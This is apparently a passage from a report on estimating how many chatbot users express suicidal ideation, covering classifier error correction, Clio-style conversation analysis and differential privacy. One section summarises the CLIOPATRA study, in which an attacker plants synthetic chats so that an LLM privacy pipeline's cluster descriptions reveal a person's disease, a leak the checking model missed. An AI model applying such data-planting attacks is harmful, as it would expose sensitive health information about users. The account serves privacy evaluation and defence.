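A tuned version starts from the reviewers' count and uses the classifier only to correct for chance error in the sample. Suppose the classifier flagged 57 of the 20,000 sampled users and the reviewers found 36 cases, a rate of 0.18%. The classifier flagged 0.285% of this sample but only 0.235% of the million users, so the sample probably contains too many cases. The tuned method subtracts a fraction of that difference (about 0.56 in this example) from the reviewers' 0.18%, giving an estimate of 0.152%.

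Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that the tuned version is better still. In their simulations, where a language model judged answers with 60% accuracy, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones. The difference may not be the same when counting suicidal users, because the simulations covered only prevalences from 10% to 90% and the classifiers a company would use are much more accurate than 60%.

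The gains are smaller for rare cases. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for an estimate of 0.15%, using the imaginary classifier on a million randomly chosen users.

| Method | Whom the reviewers check | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' count alone | 20,000 random users | ±0.054 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | The same | ±0.053 |
| Prediction-powered inference | The same | ±0.048 |
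| Tuned version | The same | ±0.038 |
| Stratified audit | 1,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged users | ±0.019 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is hardly better than using only the reviewers' count. The stratified audit does best because its reviewers see 1,000 flagged users, while a random sample of 20,000 contains only about 47. For a yes-or-no label, the tuned method and the stratified audit use nearly the same arithmetic, so the stratified audit's advantage comes from choosing which users to review. A company should use a stratified audit if it can draw reviewers' samples after the classifier has run, and the tuned method if it already has a random labelled sample. With so few missed cases, the upper end of any real interval would be somewhat higher than these margins suggest.

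### Carrying the uncertainty into the published figure

A corrected estimate can look much more certain than it is. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticized the usual Rogan-Gladen interval because it treats the test's error rates as known, when they are only estimated from data.

Edwards and colleagues give an example of how much uncertainty about a test's specificity can affect the corrected prevalence. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's specificity from 32 women without HIV, one of whom wrongly tested positive. That gives a specificity of 96.9% and a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if that woman had tested negative, and below zero if one more had tested positive. Its standard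 error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

The formula they recommend adds up the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people and from having limited numbers of true cases and non-cases in the validation sample. Suppose the imaginary company validated its classifier on 100 true cases, of which it caught 90, and on 10,000 non-cases, of which it wrongly flagged 10. The corrected estimate would be 0.15%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.22%, or about 640,000 to 1.76 million people. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

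Running the classifier on all 800 million users instead of a random million would narrow the margin of error by only about 1%. A company that wants a better estimate should therefore put its effort into validation.

Companies can also calculate the interval by simulation, which is easier to adapt to complicated samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used 10,000 rounds of simulation. Each round drew a new random sample of the papers, with repeats allowed. It then drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the validation data supported and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

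That study set negative estimates to zero, which can mislead. Applying this rule to McBain and colleagues' figures would give an estimate that 0% of conversations involved mental health, which a reader might take as a finding. It would be better to publish the range and say that the error rates don't fit the data. If we take at face value a specificity of 95%, estimated from about 330 non-cases, the corrected range is zero to about 2.7%. That is about 25 times as wide as the published interval for the raw figure, which covers only sampling error.

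All of these methods treat reviewers' labels as correct, so none of them corrects reviewers' mistakes. A second reviewer should check the cases the first reviewer finds, especially the few among unflagged users, because each of those has a large effect on the estimate.

### When a new classifier breaks the trend

Regulators will often care more about whether the figure is rising or falling than about its exact level, and changing the classifier can obscure the trend. If the imaginary company replaced its classifier with one whose specificity was 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the raw share of flagged users would fall by 21%, from 0.235% to 0.185%, with no change in the users. The company might present this fall as evidence that its safeguards were working.

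Statisticians who count deaths have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1999, the United States adopted a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which changed the rules for choosing the underlying cause of a death. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) classified about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 under both sets of rules. Septicemia (blood poisoning) was the underlying cause of 17,791 of them under the old rules and 21,258 under the new rules, a ratio of 1.19. For viral hepatitis, the ratio was 0.83. Someone who saw septicemia deaths rise by a fifth in 1999 could therefore tell that the new rules explained most or all of the increase.

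A company can do the same by running both versions of its classifier on the same random sample of users in the same week. In the example, the new version flags 0.185% of users and the old one flags 0.235%, a ratio of 0.787. If the new version flags 0.200% of users a few months later, the company can divide by 0.787 and report a rise from 0.235% to 0.254% on the old scale.

When cases are rare, the ratio between the two versions' flag rates changes with prevalence, because the number of false flags stays about the same when the number of true cases changes. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.30%, the old version would flag 0.370% of users and the new one 0.320%, a ratio of 0.86. A company still using 0.79 to convert new flag rates to the old scale would overstate the increase. It is safer to correct each version with its own audit and use the overlap to check that both give the same prevalence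 for the same week. If they don't, at least one of the audits is wrong.

Comparing which users the two versions flag also requires little reading. Among a million users, the old version would flag about 2,350 and the new one about 1,850. If the old version flagged everyone the new one did, they would disagree about only about 500 people. Reviewers can read just those users' flagged conversations to find out whether the new version dropped false flags or real cases. In practice, each version would flag some users the other missed, so they would disagree about more than 500.

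Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest keeps using a fixed version of its language model where possible and tests each update against human labels. When it changes the model that produces risk scores, it runs the old and new versions together and checks that the estimates agree. It also relabels earlier samples when its policies change, so that old and new figures follow the same definition.

Relabeling old conversations is harder when the chats are private. If a company deletes its samples quickly, as it should, it can't apply a new classifier to last year's conversations. It therefore has to run the old and new classifiers together before it retires the old one. This takes planning if another company supplies the language model and can withdraw it.

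Policy changes can also move a figure, and a public record makes them easier to spot. YouTube keeps a log of changes to its enforcement statistics. In one entry, it explains that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised its violative view rate in 2025. In another, it corrects the number of comments removed in one quarter from about 843 million to 894 million, because a software bug had caused an undercount.

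Sometimes no adjustment can make old and new estimates comparable. The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health had long relied on in-person interviews, but from 2021 many people answered online. SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the survey, found that the two kinds of answers differed in ways too inconsistent to correct with weights, and it advises against comparing estimates from 2021 onwards with earlier ones. If a chatbot company's old and new classifiers disagree in different ways from week to week, it should likewise avoid comparing estimates across the change, start a new series and clearly mark the break.

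## Analysing conversations without people reading them

Correcting a count requires reviewers to read the conversations of thousands of users, most of whom never mentioned suicide. A company can reduce that reading by having a language model process the conversations and showing staff only totals and short descriptions. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, though most of the research uses the older name.

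### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses the system to learn what people do with Claude. Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes them in five steps:

1. A small language model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
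2. A program tallies the answers that come from a fixed list. It turns free-text answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The program drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
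5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the remaining titles, descriptions and counts, while the conversations stay on restricted servers. In 2024, Anthropic estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and at least 92% in every language. On a second set, about harmful or unethical subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Staff also checked the model's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, but a summary could easily omit a passing remark about wanting to be dead, because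 it isn't a request.

Clio's 94% accuracy is good enough to describe broad topics but not to count rare ones. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of conversations, and the 6% of conversations that Clio misclassifies are spread evenly over the 19 wrong topics. Clio would then wrongly assign about 0.3% of all conversations to the rare topic, which would appear to make up about 0.4%.

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by having a model rate text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or an organization. That share fell to 1.5% after the summary step, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples.

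Anthropic can switch off these protections. When its safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized people can see those results. A company that used such a tool this way on suicidal users would create a list of their accounts, which it doesn't need in order to count them.

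### Counting one category or discovering topics

Anthropic designed Clio mainly to discover uses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. Measuring prevalence takes only a single question with a fixed list of answers. A company could give the model its definition of a case, have it answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each conversation, and count the answers. Clio can already screen conversations with yes-or-no questions. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used this feature to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then sorted them into clusters. A company that only wanted a count could skip the clustering.

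Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how many conversations involve suicidal users. Clio puts each conversation into one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Someone might ask about unpaid rent for 20 messages and then write that their family would be better off without them. Clio might put that conversation in a cluster about housing debt, but checking each conversation with a yes-or-no question about suicidal ideation could still identify it.

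The clusters also change between runs on the same data. Clio may split one topic across several clusters because the model worded its summaries differently, or merge small clusters that have little in common. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence, and clusters to find out what each category contains.

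A minimum group size for publication can remove a rare category from the results. If 0.10% of conversations involve suicidal ideation, a sample of 250,000 contains about 250 such conversations. In December 2024, a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison quoted a video about Clio that stated a goal of having no cluster with fewer than 1,000 users. That rule would exclude the whole category. With a minimum of 50, the total could be published, but if one in ten of these conversations were at Columbia levels 4 or 5, those 25 would be too few to report as a separate group.

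A company can solve this with a larger sample. Five million conversations would contain about 5,000 cases, including 500 at the top two levels. At Anthropic's 2024 prices, the model's answers would cost about $2,250, which is affordable. But the model would have to process 20 times as many conversations, nearly all of them unrelated to suicide.

Clusters can still help with a count by showing where a classifier makes mistakes. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags on 500,000 conversations with a separate model's rating of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of fictional role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged many requests for help with résumés and some discussions of Dungeons & Dragons.

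A company could similarly look for clusters where a second model often finds suicidal ideation but the classifier rarely does, and have reviewers read a few conversations from each. This would not replace a random sample, since Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

### The 2025 study of emotional conversations

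Anthropic used Clio to estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective". Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported that companionship and role-play together made up 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic's study shows how counting conversations in fixed categories works in practice, and that the counts still need considerable checking.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025. A model first set aside conversations that were mainly for producing content, such as cover letters or short stories. It then labelled each remaining conversation with one or more categories, including counseling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship and romantic role-play, or as "other".

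Suicidal ideation was not one of the categories. Most suicidal users would presumably have been counted under counseling, along with people who wanted help with a career or a marriage. The first step may have excluded others if they expressed their thoughts in a story they asked Claude to write.

To check the labels, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share data with Anthropic, for example by submitting feedback. They agreed with the model 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was for producing content and 84.3% of the time on the type of affective conversation. Anthropic had set 80% agreement as satisfactory.

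These rates aren't enough to determine how accurate the 2.9% is. A random sample of 100 would contain only about three affective conversations, so a model that always answered "other" would agree with the reviewers about 97% of the time. The actual sample probably contained many more than three. Correcting the 2.9% would require knowing how often the model wrongly labelled ordinary conversations as affective, which Anthropic did not report. If it did so 1% of the time, about a third of the conversations counted in the 2.9% would be mislabelled.

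The study also counted conversations rather than people, so someone who had 100 conversations during those two weeks was about 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who had one. No category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few heavy users did not dominate the results, but the sample can't show what share of users had an affective conversation.

### What outside researchers received in 2026

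Until 2026, Anthropic chose which questions to study about Claude conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which outside groups chose them instead. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and returned only cluster descriptions and totals.

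Researchers have used such a system to study a range of questions. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, such as legal or financial questions. Oxford's early results linked Claude's warmth to more positive feelings among users. METR, which studied programming sessions, found early signs that newer models save users more time.

Anthropic limited its right to review the research to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish, even if the results embarrassed the company. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and made the final decision on which data to share. Its staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and redacted or removed some.

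| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says that it shared most descriptions of misuse and redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers what it had changed and why. Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters, and the Oxford figures leave that question out.

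These shares are small for a study of how people work, but large compared with the share of conversations about suicide. If that share is 0.10%, a company could remove all those conversations and still report that it had changed less than 1% of the data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. The safest way to count is to tally conversations against a fixed list, which has no description to redact, and to agree beforehand that the company will withhold a total only if it falls below a stated size.

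The pilot also showed that it is hard to write a good question without seeing the conversations. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the model's answers against the public conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A question about suicidal ideation could fail in the same way, for example if it didn't account for how people who use Claude mainly for work express such thoughts.

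### MHUsage

OpenAI and Anthropic also scanned their users' chats for an outside evaluation of mental health safety. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, tested 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who showed signs of suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. To help Transluce make those users write like real people, the two companies sent it anonymized patterns from chats over a set period, not the conversations, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026).

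In August 2026 Transluce released a dataset called MHUsage, which describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. It contains no transcripts of those chats. Transluce did publish transcripts in a companion dataset, SimMH-Chat, but they all come from simulated users. It also published a template of the legal agreements it had signed with the companies, so readers can judge how independent the work was.

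MHUsage could help a company write more realistic test conversations for its classifier, which is useful because reserved users are hard to simulate. But it can't replace a count, because to calculate prevalence from its descriptions of mental health conversations, a reader would also need to know how many conversations of all kinds the companies scanned and whether both used the same definition.

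### The Cliopatra study

Clio's defenses depend largely on language models leaving out private details when told to. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat these defenses in *CLIOPATRA*. They built their own version of Clio and gave it 1,000 public WildChat conversations and one synthetic chat in which an imaginary patient discussed symptoms and a disease. They repeated this for 100 imaginary patients and used no real user's medical data.

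The attacker in the experiment could add chats to the collection, knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and saw only the system's output. When the system ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases. A language model guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%. When the system ran on Qwen models, the attacker succeeded in 81% of cases. When the attacker knew five symptoms, this rose to 93%, compared with 50% for guessing.

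The attacker could also tell when the output had revealed the disease, and in those cases the answer was always right. Clio's final privacy check did not help. In one test, 205 clusters revealed a patient's disease, and the checking model rejected none of them and gave more than half the best possible privacy score.

The attack worked less well on larger collections. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the system ran on Claude, the success rate fell from 63% with 1,000 conversations to 54% with 10,000 and 52% with 100,000, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations each, so the average user's risk was probably small. But the attack still revealed the disease in two chats at the largest size, and a low average risk would not reassure someone who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy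 system should be judged by its worst case.

The leaks came through the written descriptions of clusters. A single total for a category chosen beforehand has no description, so this attack would not work on it. That is another reason to publish the count separately from any account of what suicidal users talk about. Totals can leak information in other ways, which differential privacy is designed to limit.

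### Desfontaines's criticism and Anthropic's reply

In *Research highlight*, a post on his privacy blog, Damien Desfontaines used the attack to criticize how Anthropic had argued that its system protected privacy. He wrote that people easily convince themselves that improvised protections work better than they do. The 2024 paper had considered that personal details might slip through and that results might expose a community, but not that someone might plant data. He pointed out that cryptographers don't take a new protocol seriously unless its designers explain what an attacker can do and why the protocol would withstand it. He thought privacy systems should meet the same standard.

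In a footnote he conceded that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, probably had reasonable security, and analysed only a sample of conversations. He objected that Anthropic's privacy analysis didn't rely on any of these conditions. Anthropic presented the design itself as private, which implied that it would still be safe under looser conditions.

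In August 2026 Anthropic published the aggregate results of the three pilot studies, so anyone could examine them. It also published a threat model, which sets out the attacks a system has to withstand. This is close to what Desfontaines had asked for, though it does not include a mathematical guarantee.

The threat model takes its test of anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which has three criteria:

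| Criterion | What it requires of the published data |
|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual |

A weekly total for all users passes easily. But a published figure showing that every user in some small group had been flagged would fail the third criterion, even though it singled nobody out, because anyone who knew a member of the group would learn that the classifier had flagged that person.

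Anthropic assumes that the attacker is what Britain's data protection regulator calls a "motivated intruder", a competent person who uses any public source to identify someone, and that this person also has the most capable AI models available. It says the acceptable size of a group depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster down to 20 people who like swimming matters less than narrowing it down to 20 who want advice on ending a relationship. Suicidal thoughts are more sensitive than either, so they call for a larger minimum group size.

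Anthropic argues that an attacker planting chats would not know when the company was sampling or what its researchers were asking, because it publishes the dates only after a study. The planted chats would also have to be picked in a random sample, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

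The argument about sampling is strong, and the results for larger collections support it. The argument about automated review is weak, since the checking model in the Cliopatra experiments missed every leak. Human review is untested. Annamalai and colleagues tried a version of the attack meant to be harder for people to spot, which worked about as well as the original, but they didn't test it on any human inspectors.

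Anthropic commissioned an outside test of the published data. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London its threat model, the clusters from the three studies and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the testers could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a violation because the link did not identify a person or small group, but it said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

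This is good evidence that the three sets of results are safe to publish. It doesn't address the Cliopatra study, because the testers worked from finished clusters and could not have planted anything in the sample. The threat model also excludes Anthropic's internal use of Clio, its general handling of user data and the security of its servers. These may pose larger risks to a suicidal user, since a thief or a court would want the conversations themselves.

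### Errors peculiar to this method

A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will answer even when the conversation contains nothing relevant. Anthropic gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running, where the model might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a sedentary hobby. If a company asked the model to give every user a Columbia level from 1 to 5, people who wanted a recipe would get a level too. The company should include a "none" option or ask the question only about conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

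The descriptions also tend to overstate harm. Clio instructs the model to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Suppose a cluster holds 500 conversations with exhausted students, 20 of whom wrote that they wanted to die. The model might title it "Express suicidal despair about exams", and a journalist who took the title literally would report 500 cases instead of 20.

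Tallies may have a milder form of the same bias. The 2025 study's yes-or-no questions came with an instruction not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics, which could make the model more likely to answer yes. A company can check this by running the questions with and without the instruction on the same validation sample.

Anthropic warns against using its published accuracy figures to support findings of this kind. It found that about 3% of conversations were in the wrong cluster, but that figure came from questions about topics. The 2024 paper did not validate questions about a user's emotional state, which are closer to a question about suicidal ideation.

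Readers can sometimes recover a small number that a publisher has withheld by subtracting the published numbers from the total. Suppose a company reports on 40,000 users in one age group, of whom 39,925 showed no suicidal ideation and 68 were at Columbia levels 1 to 3. Even if the company withholds the number at levels 4 and 5 because it is below 50, readers can work out that it is 7.

Anthropic does not treat recovering a withheld count as a privacy harm unless it leads to one of the disclosures in its threat model. That seems reasonable for frustration, but a company should be stricter about severe suicidal ideation in a small group. It can withhold a second category, so that subtraction gives only the sum of the two, or merge the levels before publishing.

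Errors in the question are the hardest to notice because nobody reads the conversations behind the answers, and a misworded question still produces neat categories and plausible percentages. Anthropic's staff caught the faulty Oxford question because the clusters looked wrong, but a single percentage gives reviewers much less to check. If a company reported 0.3% when the true figure was 0.1%, reviewers could not detect the mistake from the output.

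### What outsiders cannot check, and what secure hardware could add

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, notes that independent evaluators must take the companies' usage reports "at face value". Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, likewise says in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that no independent source can corroborate the reports.

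In the 2026 pilot, outside researchers did some of the work, but Anthropic kept the data. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, and anyone can now check their arithmetic against the published results. But outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic drew the sample at random and left out only the accounts it said it did, or that the model answered the questions as written. For a count of suicidal users, they would also want to know whether the company had tried several versions of the question and published the lowest result.

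Secure hardware could settle some of these doubts. Certain processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see into. The processor then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. A company could publish its counting program, including the model, the question and the minimum group size, and run it on such a processor. An auditor could compare the attestation with the published program and confirm that the program released only the totals and kept no answers about individual users. A public log of every run would also show whether the company had tried other questions first.

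An attestation can't show that the company supplied the right conversations. The company could leave out an age group or a bad week, and the program would still count the rest correctly. An auditor can make this harder by having the company commit to a list of the week's accounts, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, before the auditor picks the random numbers used to choose the sample. The company then couldn't change the sample after seeing which accounts were in it, but it could still have left accounts off the list.

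Users would have to trust the hardware manufacturer as well as the chatbot company, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from earlier designs of this hardware. The company would still hold the original conversations outside the sealed area, under its ordinary retention rules. Secure hardware also doesn't ensure that the model recognizes suicidal ideation, so some people would still have to read a sample of conversations to check its accuracy.

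## Adding noise so that no one person can be inferred

Correct totals can reveal something about one person even if nobody sees the conversations. Suppose an employer gives its staff a chatbot, and the company that runs it publishes two figures for the same week. Its classifier flagged 12 of the 4,000 employees as suicidal, and 11 of the 3,999 who work during the day. Anyone who knows the one night guard can work out that the classifier flagged him. Both groups have thousands of members, so a rule against reporting on small groups would not have prevented this.

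Under differential privacy, the company adds a small random number to each count before publishing it, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of one comes from a single person or from the noise.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006. Let *M* be the method that turns users' data into a published figure, including the random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be any two sets of data that are identical except that one of them includes one extra user. The method is differentially private, with strength ε (epsilon), if for every set of possible results *S*:

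Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. That factor is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10, so a smaller ε gives more protection.

The factor also limits what a reader can learn. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that the guard was flagged, which is odds of 1 to 99. A count published at epsilon 1 can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, or a probability of about 2.7%. The maximum probability is 60% at epsilon 5 and more than 99% at epsilon 10. These limits hold even if the colleague already knows whether the classifier flagged each of the other 3,999 employees.

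Many systems use a slightly looser definition that adds a very small number, delta, to the right-hand side to allow for rare results that break the limit.

### The user as the protected unit

The definition compares data with and without one user. A company could instead compare data with and without one message or conversation, which is easier to satisfy but protects people much less. The people who disclose most would get the least protection, because epsilon adds up across their messages. If epsilon is 1 for each message, someone who sends 130 messages about suicide in a week has a total epsilon of 130, which is effectively no protection.

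Protecting users is easy for the weekly count in this report's specification because it counts each account once, however much its owner writes. Someone with two accounts would get a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 2 instead of 1.

Other statistics need an explicit limit on each person's contribution. In 2020 Google published trends in searches for about 400 symptoms and health conditions, including suicidal ideation. Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset*, explain that a user could add at most one search a day to any one count and affect at most three counts at each geographic level. Google randomly discarded anything over these limits. About 75% of users searched for three symptoms or fewer in a day, so it lost relatively little data.

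An epsilon therefore means little unless the company also states what it protects and for how long. Google's epsilon was 1.68 for one user's searches on one day, so someone who searched for symptoms every day for a year would have a total epsilon of about 613. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers advice for people who have to judge such promises.

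### Laplace noise for a single count

The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls equally on both sides. Its probability density at *x* is (ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|*x*|).

This method meets the definition. Suppose the company uses epsilon 1 and publishes the figure 31. The noise was 0 if the true count is 31, and 1 if the true count is 30. Those noise values have densities of 0.5 and 0.5 × e^(−1), or about 0.18. The first density is e times the second, or about 2.72 times, which is exactly the permitted factor. The ratio can't be larger for any other published figure, because one user changes the count by one, and so changes the noise needed to reach that figure by one.

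The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 1.4 users when ε is 1. At that setting, the noise is less than three users in either direction 95% of the time. Its size doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot, so a company that flagged 1.2 million users would publish a figure that was typically wrong by one or two.

An app with 20,000 weekly users would have about 30 cases at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, so the noise would be about 5% of that count. If each user independently has a 0.15% chance of being a case, the count would also vary by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, four times that of the noise.

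### Small apps and small groups

The noise becomes a serious problem when the same app divides its figures by state and age. With 50 states and five age groups, the table has 250 cells, which average 80 users and 0.12 cases each. Each user belongs to only one cell, so the company can add noise to every cell and the whole table still has an epsilon of 1. But the noise in each cell is more than ten times the average number of cases.

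About 220 of the cells would contain no cases. If the company rounded its noisy counts to whole numbers, about 67 of these empty cells would appear to have at least one suicidal user, and about nine would appear to have three or more. Others would show negative numbers. If the company replaced these with zero, nothing would cancel the positive errors, and the empty cells would add about 110 nonexistent users to a true total of 30.

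Google had the same problem with searches in small counties. It divided its epsilon among three geographic levels and gave nearly two-thirds of it to counties, where the numbers were smallest. The noise in a count had a standard deviation of about 25 for a country, 11 for a state and 4 for a county. Google published weekly figures where daily ones would have been too unreliable, and it dropped any figure that had less than a 50% chance of being within 25% of its true value.

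That last rule is too lenient for suicide. At epsilon 1, it would allow a company to publish any count of about three or more. Requiring a 95% chance that the noisy count is within 25% of the true count would raise the minimum to about 12. But Google's rule has an advantage over Anthropic's minimum group sizes. Google decided what to drop by looking only at the noisy figures, so a missing figure revealed nothing more about the people behind it.

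No method can produce a useful table of 250 cells from 30 cases. The app could publish its total and perhaps a split into two age groups. OpenAI could publish the whole table for ChatGPT, since 1.2 million cases would average 4,800 per cell.

### Randomised answers on each device

With Laplace noise, the company still knows the true count and which accounts it includes. In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to its own answer before sending it, so the company never receives a reliable label for anyone. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that the definition of differential privacy must then hold for any two answers a device might give.

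The idea is older than differential privacy. Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed a way to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. Out of the interviewer's sight, each person spins a spinner that points to group A or group B with known probabilities, then says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer can't tell for certain which group any one person belongs to but can estimate the share of people in group A. Warner noted that this is mathematically the same as having people tell the truth with a known probability and lie otherwise.

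For a chatbot, a classifier on the user's phone would decide whether to flag the week's conversations, and the phone would then report the true answer with probability *p*. To get an epsilon of 1, the truth has to be 2.72 times as likely as the lie, so *p* is 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73.1%. If π is the true share of flagged users, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

yes share = 0.731 × π + 0.269 × (1 − π)

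Solving for π gives:

π = (yes share − 0.269) ÷ 0.462

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, for a test with 73.1% sensitivity and specificity. Here the company knows both rates exactly because it chose them.

This method makes the random error much larger. When flagged users are rare, about 26.9% of phones answer "yes", nearly all of them falsely. The standard error of the yes share among *n* users is √(0.269 × 0.731 ÷ *n*), or 0.443 ÷ √*n*. Dividing by 0.462 gives a standard error of about 0.96 ÷ √*n* for the estimated share of flagged users. The table compares this with Laplace noise, using epsilon 1 for both and a true share of 0.15%.

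| Weekly users | Flagged users | Laplace noise on the total | Noise from randomised answers | The same, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 1,200,000 | 1.4 users | 27,000 users | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 1.4 users | 960 users | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 1.4 users | 136 users | 0.7 |

ChatGPT could use randomised answers for its overall figure without losing much precision. A service with a million users would get a 95% interval of about 0.19 percentage points either way, which is more than the 0.15% prevalence being measured. For the small app, the method is useless. Warner calculated that if half the population were in the group being counted and people told the truth 75% of the time, a randomised survey would need four times as many people as one with honest direct answers. At a prevalence of 0.15% and epsilon 1, a randomised survey needs about 600 times as many.

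A larger epsilon reduces the error but weakens privacy. At an epsilon of 4, the error for a million users falls to about 0.014 percentage points, and a flagged user is 55 times as likely as any other user to be reported as a "yes".

### Who has to be trusted

With Laplace noise, users have to trust the company to label their conversations, keep the labels safe, add the noise and delete the labels afterwards. With randomised answers, they have to trust only the software on their phones, although the company usually writes that too. Someone who stole all the answers would learn little about any one user. If the classifier flagged 0.235% of users, as in the earlier example, only about 0.6% of the accounts that answered "yes" would belong to flagged users.

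Randomised answers give users of most chatbots little protection from the company, because the phone also sends the conversation to the company's servers so that the model can reply, and the company could read it there. They make sense for a chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device, or if a company wanted to report to an outside body without giving it a list of accounts.

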